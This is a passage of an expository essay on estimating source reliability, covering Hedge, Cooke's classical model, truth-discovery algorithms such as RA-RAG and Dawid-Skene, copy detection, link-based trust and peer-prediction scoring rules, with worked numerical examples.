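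The number η (eta) sets how quickly Hedge reacts. With 100 sources and 1,000 questions, the standard choice is about 0.19. A source that gave a 20% chance to something that happened has a loss of 0.64 and keeps 88% of its weight, so one bad forecast has a limited effect. But small differences add up. If one source's average loss is 0.05 higher than another's, its weight after 1,000 questions will be about 15,000 times smaller.

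Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that Hedge's total loss over T questions exceeds that of the best single source by at most

√((T/2) ln N)

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. If every weight starts at 1, the sum starts at N, and it can never fall below the best source's weight, which is exp(−η × that source's total loss). But whenever Hedge incurs a loss, the sum shrinks by a nearly matching amount. If Hedge lost far more than the best source did, the sum would fall below that source's weight, which is impossible. Hedge's total loss can therefore exceed the best source's by at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the best choice of η turns this bound into the formula above.

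For 100 sources and 1,000 questions, the maximum excess is 48 in total, or about 0.048 per question. Ten thousand sources would raise the excess per question only to 0.068, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of sources. Four times as many questions would halve the excess per question. Freund and Schapire make no assumptions about where the losses come from, so the guarantee holds even if an enemy who can see the weights decides which sources will be wrong next.

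An excess of 0.048 is still fairly large, since the gap between Source A and Source B was only 0.0575. The formula covers the worst case for a broad class of losses, and Freund and Schapire note that some losses allow better results. The Brier score is one of them. With η set to 0.5, the total excess is at most 2 ln N, however many questions there are. For 100 sources that is 9.2, or less than 0.01 per question over 1,000 questions.

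Hedge is especially useful for limiting the effect of builders' opinions, because its starting weights don't have to be equal. Suppose a builder despises the source that turns out to be the best, and gives it a millionth of the total starting weight. With the Brier score and the same η, the excess over that source is at most 28 in total instead of 9.2. The harm from the builder's prejudice therefore has a fixed limit, and its effect per question shrinks as more answers come in. The exception is a starting weight of zero, which multiplication can't raise. If a builder leaves a source off a closed list, like the one NewsGuard AI uses, that source can't gain weight however accurate it is.

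The guarantee has four limits. It compares Hedge with the best source available, so if all 100 sources repeat the same falsehood, Hedge will repeat it too. It limits only the total loss, so Hedge can still give a terrible answer to the most important question. It compares Hedge with a single source over the whole period, although the best source on medicine may be a poor one on elections. And it doesn't cover disputes that nobody ever settles, because it requires an answer to every question.

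The basic version also assumes that every source answers every question, which is rarely true of newspapers. Hedge's weights don't rise linearly with a source's score, so a source that cares only about its share of the weight may sometimes gain by misstating its view.

### Cooke's classical model

Many important questions have numbers as answers, such as how far a volcano's ash will spread or how long a reactor part will last. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for combining experts' estimates of such numbers and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Researchers call it the classical model and have used it for questions about nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions.

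Each expert answers the questions of interest along with some test questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the researchers know or will soon find out. For every question the expert gives three numbers, and the truth should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, 50% of being below the middle one, and 95% of being below the highest. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

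The researchers then compare those expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s. They add up s × ln(s/p) over the four bands and multiply the sum by twice the number of test questions. A standard chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom turns the result into a probability, called the calibration score. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse through bad luck.

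On 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect two answers to fall outside the range between the expert's lowest and highest numbers. If the true answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 into one expert's four bands, four are outside the range, and the calibration score is 0.62. A second expert's ranges are too narrow, and the answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5. Ten are outside, and the score is 0.00014.

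Calibration alone would reward experts who give enormous ranges, so each expert also gets an information score, which rises as the ranges become narrower compared with those of the whole group. The weight is the product of the two scores:

weight = calibration score × information score

Even if the second expert's information score were twice the first's, the second expert would get less than 0.1% of the total weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the researchers choose the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions. Cooke designed the weights so that, over many questions, experts get the highest expected weight by stating what they really believe, which an ordinary cut-off would not achieve.

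The classical model penalizes overconfidence much more harshly than the Brier score does. Source B was overconfident, but a listener could correct its numbers and learn more from it than from Source A. The classical model doesn't correct experts' ranges, so it gives almost no weight to an expert who might be very useful after a correction.

When sources already publish their forecasts as ranges, as many central banks do for inflation, an AI could apply the model without interviewing anyone. Twenty old forecasts would be enough to calculate a score. Most news outlets never publish forecasts of this kind.

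### Automated reliability tracking

All these methods require checking old claims, which used to take too much work to do for thousands of sources. Forethought argues that language models have made this practical. It outlines a browser tool that would show how reliable a public figure or organisation has been and warn users about those with bad records.

The tool would collect a source's public statements. A language model would sample these, date each claim, and label it as a factual claim, a prediction or a promise. It would check factual claims against primary sources, such as official data or original documents. It would compare predictions with what happened and check whether the source kept its promises on time. The tool would rate each type of claim separately, and users could inspect individual judgements and change the method. It might also find patterns, such as a chief executive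 who is accurate about current products but always too optimistic about the next one.

Forethought estimates that checking one claim would take thousands of tokens (the pieces of words that AI companies charge for), and that a useful record would need between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. At late-2025 prices, each source would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. That might be too much for one reader, but an AI company could use each rating millions of times. At $100 each, rating ten thousand sources would cost a million dollars.

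Forethought considers this more or less feasible already and notes that early prototypes exist, but lists several difficulties. For claims in controversial fields, it suggests marking them as controversial or letting users name the sources they trust. Marking them is safe but leaves no track record on the subjects people argue about most. Letting users choose means the AI still inherits its trust, only from the user instead of the builder. The language model that does the checking may also have inherited opinions about which documents count as good evidence. Predictions are less exposed to this problem because anyone can see later whether an election or a rate cut happened.

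Sources might also respond to being tracked by making only safe, boring predictions, since a pundit who predicts only near-certain events would have an excellent record. Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims, though someone would then have to define "interesting". Comparing predictions with a baseline partly solves this problem, because a source gains nothing by predicting what everyone already expects.

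Sources can also delete their failures. Suppose a pundit makes 100 predictions, gets 60 right, and later removes 30 of the 40 that were wrong. That leaves 60 right out of 70. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added, the Beta estimate is 85% instead of 60%. Forethought proposes tracking who deletes claims, which works only if the tool saved the claims before they disappeared.

Foresight Arena, which Devnull launched in 2026, prevents deletion from the start. Before the deadline, each AI submits a code calculated from its forecasts and a secret number. The code reveals nothing about the forecasts, but changing any of them would produce a different code. After the deadline, the AI publishes its forecasts and the secret number, and a program checks that they match the code. The codes and forecasts are stored on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party, including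 the organisers, can edit. This works for sources that agree to take part, but a newspaper columnist has no reason to sign up, so a tracker would have to save a copy of each column as it came out.

The social problems may be harder. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps launch rival tools that give them better scores, and it worries about lawsuits. It recommends publishing the method and making clear that the ratings are only what the method produced, though NewsGuard also publishes its criteria and still ended up in court.

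Even with a complete archive, good records take a long time to build. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if an AI's true Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's, the contest would need about 350 settled predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An advantage of 0.01 would take about four times as many. AI forecasters can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon and then wait for the results, but a columnist who makes one checkable prediction a week would need almost seven years to reach 350.

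## The case for estimating reliability from agreement

Some researchers would compare sources with one another now instead of waiting years for track records to build up. They would give more weight to sources that other good sources tend to confirm, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The argument is that most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose two sources work independently, each is right 80% of the time, and every question has nine plausible wrong answers. Both will give the right answer 64% of the time, but they will give the same wrong answer less than 0.5% of the time, so when they agree, they are right more than 99% of the time. A source is therefore probably accurate if it often agrees with others and probably inaccurate if it rarely does, even if nobody ever checks an answer.

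With this approach, builders don't have to name any good sources or compile an answer key. Complete keys are very hard to get, as *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) notes. There is also plenty of disagreement to learn from. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues studied stock and flight data they had expected to be fairly clean, and found many inconsistencies and some very inaccurate sources.

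### The truth discovery loop

Truth discovery is the name for algorithms that estimate the true answers and the sources' reliability together. Each estimate depends on the other, so the algorithms start with a guess and improve it in a loop:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the chosen ones.
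4. Turn the scores into new weights and return to step 2, until the answers stop changing.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes a Google search for the height of Mount Everest. The top results included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. 29,035 appeared most often, so it would win a plain vote, but the survey treats Wikipedia's figure of 29,029 as the true one. The loop can choose a minority answer like this if the sources that gave it have done well on other questions.

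Suppose five sources answer ten questions. Two get everything right, while the other three each get four wrong, but no two sources ever give the same wrong answer to a question. Each right answer then gets at least two votes and each wrong answer at most one, so the vote is right all ten times. The loop therefore gives the first two sources 100% and the others 60%, which are their true accuracies, without anyone having to supply the correct answers.

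For numerical claims, a weighted average replaces the vote, and a source loses more credit the further it was from the result. Other versions treat the truths and the reliabilities as unknowns in a probability model, though in practice they usually alternate between the same two steps.

### Patient records and three-way comparisons

The idea is older than the web. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Instead of a single score, the model gives each observer a table of error rates showing how often they record each response for each possible truth. For example, one doctor might call 30% of healthy patients ill but never miss a sick one. A diagnosis of "ill" from that doctor is fairly weak evidence, while "healthy" is conclusive.

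The algorithm first uses the current error rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer for each patient. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates, and repeats. Because it keeps the probabilities instead of picking one answer as true, a patient whose possible answers are almost equally probable has less effect on anyone's estimated error rates.

For yes-or-no questions, three sources are enough to calculate reliability directly. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, measure a source's reliability as θ = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that it is right. A perfect source has θ = 1, a guesser has 0, and a source that is always wrong has −1. If two sources make mistakes independently, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree is

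C₁₂ = θ₁ × θ₂

Three sources give three such products, from which anyone can find the reliability of each:

θ₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃

Suppose the first and second sources agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three values of C are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So θ₁² is 0.64 and θ₁ is 0.8, which means the first source is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

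Once each source's reliability p is known, its best weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. With these weights, the second and third sources together only just outweigh the first.

This result is probably the best argument for the approach, since it recovers exact accuracies from agreement alone. But it assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. It also takes 0.8 as the square root of 0.64, although −0.8 is a square root too.

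### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied a version of the loop to 2.8 billion simple claims, such as a person's nationality, that software had extracted from web pages. Their model initially sets every source's accuracy to 80%. It calculates how probable each claim is from the accuracy of the sources that make it, then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, and repeats both steps.

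The main difficulty was that the extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. In the researchers' example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs read the pages and together report each nationality twelve times. The model therefore estimates the programs' error rates separately from the pages', so that a program's misreading doesn't lower a page's estimated reliability. An AI that reads its sources through a language model needs a similar precaution.

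The researchers gave Knowledge-Based Trust scores to 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They manually checked 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed for reasons such as stating only trivial facts. Only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of how well other pages link to a page, so an obscure but accurate site could score well. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for Knowledge-Based Trust.

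When the researchers set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a public database of facts, the model's average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. However, they also graded the model against Freebase, so some of the improvement may be circular.

### RA-RAG

Hwang, Park and colleagues adapted the loop for retrieval in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024, revised 2025). They call their system RA-RAG.

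RA-RAG keeps each source's documents separate. It estimates reliability using test questions that have no answers attached. For each question and each source, it fetches the source's three most relevant documents and asks a language model to answer from those alone. A second program replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and a third groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".

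Every source starts with a weight *v* of 1. The system chooses the answer whose supporters have the greatest total weight, then updates each source:

w = answers that match the chosen ones / questions the source answered

v = Nw − 1

N is the number of sources, and so the largest number of different answers they could give. A source that guessed at random among N answers would be right 1/N of the time, so its weight would be zero. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1.

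To answer a question, RA-RAG consults sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the amount of text the model processed by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

In one test, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A plain vote picks 2018. But RA-RAG had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 26% and 32%, and the third's at 89%. The resulting weights are 1.48 for 2018 and 4.34 for 2017, the correct answer.

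Hwang and colleagues also simulated attacks. They created nine sources, each with documents on about 60% of the questions. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and hostile ones 10%. RA-RAG estimated their reliability from 200 questions and then answered 1,400 others. These are the results for one set of questions, averaged over ten trials:

| Hostile sources out of nine | Plain vote | RA-RAG | Weights from true reliability |
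|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 45.4% | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

When more than four of the nine sources were hostile, plain voting got much worse, but RA-RAG performed almost as well as it would have if given every source's true reliability.

A method based on agreement could work even with seven hostile sources out of nine because each hostile source chose independently from nine wrong answers. The right answer would get about 1.5 votes on average, while the wrong answers would get 3.9 between them, or only about 0.4 each. A plain vote still got only a third of the questions right, because two or more hostile sources could happen to pick the same wrong answer on any one question. But over 200 questions, the honest sources would match the chosen answers more often than the hostile ones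 did, and the loop could build on that difference. Hwang and colleagues never tested hostile sources that all gave the same wrong answer.

They did test three real sources: two unnamed politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. To judge whether each claim was true, RA-RAG compared it with 20 results from Google News. The researchers used verdicts from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, to measure the politicians' actual reliability, and checked the X posts themselves.

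| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates ranked the three sources correctly and were never off by more than 0.08. The system's verdicts on individual claims were right about 95% of the time for Politician A and 93% for Politician B, but only 80% for the X account, because few other sources had covered its latest news. A reporter who is first with a true story could lose credit for the same reason.

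Three sources are too few to show how well the method works in general. Google's ranking also determined which pages RA-RAG compared the claims with, and those pages may have included PolitiFact's own articles. The system's builders supplied no answers, but some of its trust in sources still came from Google.

### Newer systems

RA-RAG calculates reliability in advance, so its scores can become outdated, for instance if someone hacks a reliable account. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates its scores after each answer. It scores the documents it used, then revises the usefulness and reliability scores of their sources.

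Another option is to show a language model the conflicting claims and ask it which are true. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, did this with data on books, films and flights. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses correct values or includes wrong ones. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the best prompt scored 0.78 on books, 0.82 on films and 0.91 on flights, compared with 0.70, 0.80 and 0.82 for the best older truth discovery methods.

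The model might have remembered some flight times from training, but its best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905 when the researchers replaced the flight numbers and routes with meaningless labels. They concluded that the model relied mainly on patterns of agreement. But the prompts seem to have kept the sources' names, such as the flight-tracking site FlightAware, so the model could also have favoured names it already trusted. This method is also less predictable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini on books but scored only 0.34 on flights, using the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4o-mini.

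### When sources copy one another

In the earlier example, two of the five sources answer all ten questions correctly, and the other three each get four wrong. If those three copy the same four errors from one another, the wrong answer wins each of those four questions by three votes to two.

| | Three copiers | Two accurate sources |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 100% |
| Score after the first vote | 100% | 60% |
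| New weight (v = 5w − 1) | 4 each, 12 in total | 2 each, 4 in total |

The scores are the reverse of the truth. Reweighting then increases the copiers' lead on the disputed questions from 3–2 to 12–4. The answers don't change in the next round, so the loop stops. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help. Copies add no evidence, as Goldman's example of the guru and followers shows, but the loop counts each one as an independent source.

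This also happens with real AI systems. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, gave 160 multiple-choice exam questions to thirteen AI agents built on small, openly available models. Six agents used the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and were right 43–49% of the time, while four used versions of Qwen2.5 and were right 76–83% of the time. A plain vote among all thirteen was right 62.4% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method was right only 50.0% of the time, because its answers almost always matched the most common answer among the six Llama agents. It also tended to rank weaker agents above stronger ones, with a correlation of −0.62 between estimated and true reliability.

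The algorithm was working properly. When Berti-Equille simulated thirteen agents that made their mistakes independently, Dawid and Skene's method scored 99.2% and a plain vote scored 97.8%. The problem came from agents that shared a model and so made many of the same mistakes.

### The flip symmetry

Even if no source copies another, a basic ambiguity remains. Suppose source *i* answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is right, and the sources make mistakes independently. For any proposed set of true answers, the probability of the sources' answers is a product with one factor per answer. The factor is pᵢ if source *i*'s answer matches the proposed one and 1 − pᵢ if it doesn't.

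Now reverse every true answer and replace every pᵢ with 1 − pᵢ:

- An answer that used to match no longer does. Its factor is now 1 − (1 − pᵢ), which is still pᵢ.
- An answer that didn't match now does. Its factor is the new reliability, 1 − pᵢ, which is what it was before.

Every factor is the same, so the product is the same, whatever answers the sources gave. A world of mostly accurate sources and a world of mostly inaccurate ones produce identical data, so no algorithm can distinguish the two worlds using only the sources' answers, however many questions the sources answer.

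In the earlier example, sources that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agreed with one another on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions. Sources that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree just as often, which is why the choice of square root mattered.

Bonald and Combes get a single solution by adding two assumptions. At least three sources must do better or worse than guessing, and the average value of θ must be positive, so sources are on average right more often than wrong. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, make a similar assumption about paid online workers. They point out that if every worker always lied, nobody could correct for it from the answers. They also suggest defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd agrees on. The assumption then holds automatically, but the algorithm finds the consensus, which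 may be false.

For most everyday questions, it seems reasonable to assume that sources are right more often than not. The assumption is riskier on subjects where a mistake is widespread, and somebody still has to make this assumption before looking at the data.

When questions have many possible answers, independent unreliable sources are easier to spot because they rarely give the same wrong answer. RA-RAG succeeded in its tests for this reason. Copying makes it unclear again which sources are right. In the copying example, the data would look the same if the three sources had always been right and the other two had shared four errors.

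It is easy to overlook such ambiguities. The survey by Li and colleagues illustrates truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
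| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

According to the survey, truth discovery gets all six right, including Hawaii for Obama. But sources 2 and 3 agree with each other three times and with source 1 once each, so agreement gives no reason to prefer either of them. If they have equal weight, the answers must be Virginia and Kenya when source 1 has positive weight, and Maryland and Hawaii when its weight is negative. To get both Virginia and Hawaii, the algorithm needs some other advantage for source 2, such as a tie-break on Gandhi that happens to favour it.

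### Detecting copies

The usual way to detect copying is to look for shared mistakes. Teachers use the same reasoning when two students hand in the same strange wrong answer. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava proposed such a method for websites in 2009.

Suppose again that two sources are each right 80% of the time and every question has nine wrong answers. They will share the right answer 80% of the time if one copies the other and 64% of the time if they work independently, so a shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25. They will share a wrong answer 20% of the time if one copies the other, but only 0.44% of the time if they work independently, so a shared wrong answer multiplies the odds by 45. That makes one shared wrong answer as much evidence of copying as about 17 shared right answers.

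The method depends on correctly identifying mistakes, though, and the loop misidentifies them when the copiers are in the majority. In the five-source example, it treats the copiers' four errors as true. It would then flag the two accurate sources as copiers because they share four unusual "mistakes".

Berti-Equille tested this by adding agents that all gave the same wrong answers to a set of school science questions. Once these agents were the majority, discounting agents for shared errors produced only about 46% accuracy. Discounting agents known to use the same base model gave about 86%. When the added agents hid which model they used, discounting agents that agreed unusually often, whether right or wrong, still gave about 72%.

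The last of these methods groups agents that often agree and divides each agent's vote by the size of its group, so each group gets about one vote in total. On the exam questions, it used only their answers to identify which agents shared a base model. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.6%, and the correlation between estimated and true reliability rose to +0.94.

However, sources can also agree because they are all good. Berti-Equille tried hundreds of smaller groups of agents on the exam questions. Discounting by base model beat a plain vote in 98% of the random groups in which the largest family of agents was not the most accurate, but did worse in 84% of those in which it was. When she added ten slightly altered copies of the strongest agent to the original thirteen, the plain vote's accuracy rose from 61% to 81%, while the discounted vote's stayed at about 71%.

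A builder would therefore need to know whether the biggest group is a good one. Berti-Equille tested two ways to tell without knowing the correct answers, and across all her tests neither did much better than chance. In the five-source example, discounting gives the copiers one vote as a group and the accurate pair one vote as a group. This removes the copiers' advantage but leaves the four disputed questions tied.

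Copy detection is also hard to do at scale because it compares sources in pairs. A thousand sources make about 500,000 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. In 2015, Dong and colleagues said it needed more work before they could use it on billions of web sources.

### A small set of verified answers

A few known answers can resolve these ties. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied a related problem in which only some of the data are genuine and an enemy may have chosen the rest. If half the data are fake, the fakes can be an exact copy of the genuine data shifted to a different place, so nobody can tell which half is real.

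But Charikar and colleagues proved that, for many problems, an algorithm can still produce a short list of candidate answers with at least one close to the truth, even when most of the data are fake. If a quarter of the data are genuine, for example, the list might contain about four candidates. This is possible because fake data that closely resemble the genuine data can't distort the result much, and fake data different enough to distort it a lot stand out as a separate cluster.

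A small amount of verified data can then identify the right candidate. The amount needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the list adds a fixed amount of checking. The flip symmetry leaves two candidates, which give opposite answers to every question, so one verified answer is enough to choose between them. One verified answer is also enough in the five-source example, provided it is for one of the four disputed questions. Checking any of the other six would not help, because all the sources agree on them.

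A few known answers can help a lot. Berti-Equille marked the agents on 20 exam questions and then relied on whichever did best. This was 80.5% accurate, compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote, which used no known answers. On three of her four sets of questions, it was more accurate than every method she tested for combining the agents.

How a builder uses the known answers also matters. When Berti-Equille put the correct answers into the loop for up to a fifth of the exam questions, the loop's accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. Each known answer counted as only one more observation about each agent, too little to outweigh the rest. Marking the agents separately worked much better.

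Twenty questions were enough partly because the best agents were nearly twice as accurate as the worst. Twenty questions wouldn't reliably separate two newspapers that were right 80% and 85% of the time. Once a builder has verified answers, the method partly judges sources by their track records, though it needs far fewer verified answers than marking every source from scratch would.

### Endorsement and its starting points

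Some systems look at who endorses whom instead of comparing claims. A web page that links to another page is, in effect, voting for it, and votes from pages with many good votes of their own count for more. This is circular in the same way as truth discovery, and the solution is also a loop:

tᵢ = (1 − a) × Σⱼ (tⱼ × cⱼᵢ) + a × sᵢ

Here tᵢ is the trust in page *i*, and cⱼᵢ is the share of page *j*'s endorsements that go to page *i*. The number sᵢ is page *i*'s share of a fixed supply of starting trust, and *a*, typically about 0.15, sets how much that supply counts. The algorithm starts with rough values of *t* and applies the formula repeatedly until they barely change.

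PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed for Google, treats links as endorsements and normally gives every page the same starting share. A page's score is the chance that someone who keeps following random links, and occasionally jumps to a random page, will be on that page. As the gossip sites showed, this score measures popularity better than accuracy.

TrustRank uses almost the same calculation to fight web spam, but people first inspect a small set of pages and divide all the starting trust among the good ones. Other pages can gain trust only through a chain of links from those good pages. The method relies on good pages seldom linking to spam.

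EigenTrust does something similar for file-sharing networks. Each computer rates the others by whether its past downloads from them were satisfactory. The network's designers give the starting trust to a few computers they already trust. This stops a group that rates only its own members highly from keeping all the trust that reaches it.

The starting shares can decide which sources end up trusted. Suppose the two accurate sources from the copying example link only to each other, and the three copiers link only to one another. With equal starting shares, each source gets 20% of the trust, so the copiers have 60% between them. If one accurate source gets all the starting trust, it ends up with 54%, its partner gets 46% and the copiers get nothing. If a copier gets it instead, the copiers end up with all the trust.

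Whoever picks the starting pages therefore has to name sources to trust, so the AI partly inherits that person's opinions. A verified answer can break the same tie without anyone naming a source.

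## The case for rewarding honest reports and cross-group agreement

For some questions, nobody has a verified answer, and most of the people asked may be wrong. Votes alone can't show when this happens. But people can often predict fairly well what others will say, and their past ratings show whom they usually agree with. Several methods use this extra information to reward honesty or overrule a majority, and none requires a builder to name a good source.

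### Peer prediction

When there is no answer key, paying people for agreeing with each other can reward lying, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good experience. If she is paid only for matching the next review, she can expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

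Their alternative, peer prediction, treats her report as a forecast. She says only whether her experience was good or bad. The organiser works out what that report implies about another buyer's review, then marks the resulting probability with a proper scoring rule once the other review arrives. With the logarithmic score, the buyer who had a bad experience can expect these penalties:

| Her report | Implied chance that the other review is good | Expected penalty |
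|---|---|---|
| Bad (honest) | 54% | 0.69 |
| Good (dishonest) | 71% | 0.75 |

She doesn't have to do any of the calculations herself. Only an honest report produces the forecast she really believes, and a proper scoring rule gives that forecast the highest expected score. So honesty is her best choice as long as the other buyers are honest, and the same is true for each of them. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

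The organiser can also increase the payments enough to make careful work worthwhile, or to outweigh a bribe up to a chosen size. But the organiser needs to know the starting odds and the 85% and 45% figures, and the buyers have to accept them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these numbers from past reviews and letting buyers say where they disagree.

### The Bayesian truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

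Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to do without those figures. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, plus this score for their own answer:

ln(actual share / predicted share)

An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority gives it. This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone with an unusual view usually expects it to be more common than others predict.

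Thirteen years later, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two questions to look for the correct answer. They proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. In one of their examples, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is big and famous.

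In their model, everyone knows that 20 out of 21 people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that two-thirds would do so if it weren't. Everyone also starts with odds of 7 to 5 that it is. After taking their own hunches into account, yes voters are two-thirds sure of yes and no voters are five-sixths sure of no. A yes voter then predicts a yes vote of

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86%

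The same calculation gives 5/7, or 71%, for a no voter. Two-thirds of the group vote yes, so the average prediction of the yes vote is 81%. The actual yes vote is 67%, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
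| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and the confidence levels are identical, so no method that uses only those can get both questions right.

The Philadelphia model also shows how the truth serum rewards honest answers, even wrong ones. In a large group, a no voter can expect an answer score of 0.32 for honestly saying no and −0.14 for saying yes. A yes voter can expect 0.01 for honestly saying yes and −0.55 for saying no.

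Real people behaved much as the model predicts. In an interview quoted by RetailWire, McCoy said that only a third of a group of MIT students knew Philadelphia wasn't the capital of Pennsylvania, but that the group had expected just 23% to know. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The method can't help if nobody in the group has good evidence.

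An AI can't easily apply this method to newspapers, because they publish claims but not predictions of what other newspapers will claim. It could use the method with a panel of experts or other AI models, which can provide both.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried a version of the surprisingly popular method on language models. They simulated four agents that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on questions with two options. The method was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a plain vote. Instead of asking the agents for predictions, the researchers calculated the expected votes from how often each pair had agreed across many questions. Two very accurate agents' votes predict each other well, so their agreement counts as less surprising than chance agreement between two guessers.

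Ai and colleagues then reversed the rule by calculating each agent's expected vote as if the others had given different answers. That raised accuracy in the simulation to 90.5%. The reversed rule beat a plain vote by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points on three real datasets. On exam questions where at least two of four models chose the same wrong option, it was right only 18.7% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the plain vote.

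They argue that language models have less of the shared bias that the original rule corrects in people. How they estimated the predictions may also matter, because average agreement across many questions can't reveal that a particular question is misleading. People's predictions about Philadelphia did reveal that the question was misleading.

### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Peer prediction also has dishonest equilibria. Suppose every buyer reports a good experience whatever happened. Each report implies a 71% chance that the next review will be good, and it always is, so everyone gets a penalty of only 0.34. If all buyers were honest, their average penalty would be about 0.63. So buyers do better when they all give the same uninformative report, and no buyer can gain by being honest alone.

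Newer scoring rules avoid this by giving empty answers no credit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, asked three small language models to judge whether another model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, they counted how often both said "correct" (a), both said "wrong" (d), or the two disagreed in either direction (b and c), and calculated

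ad − bc

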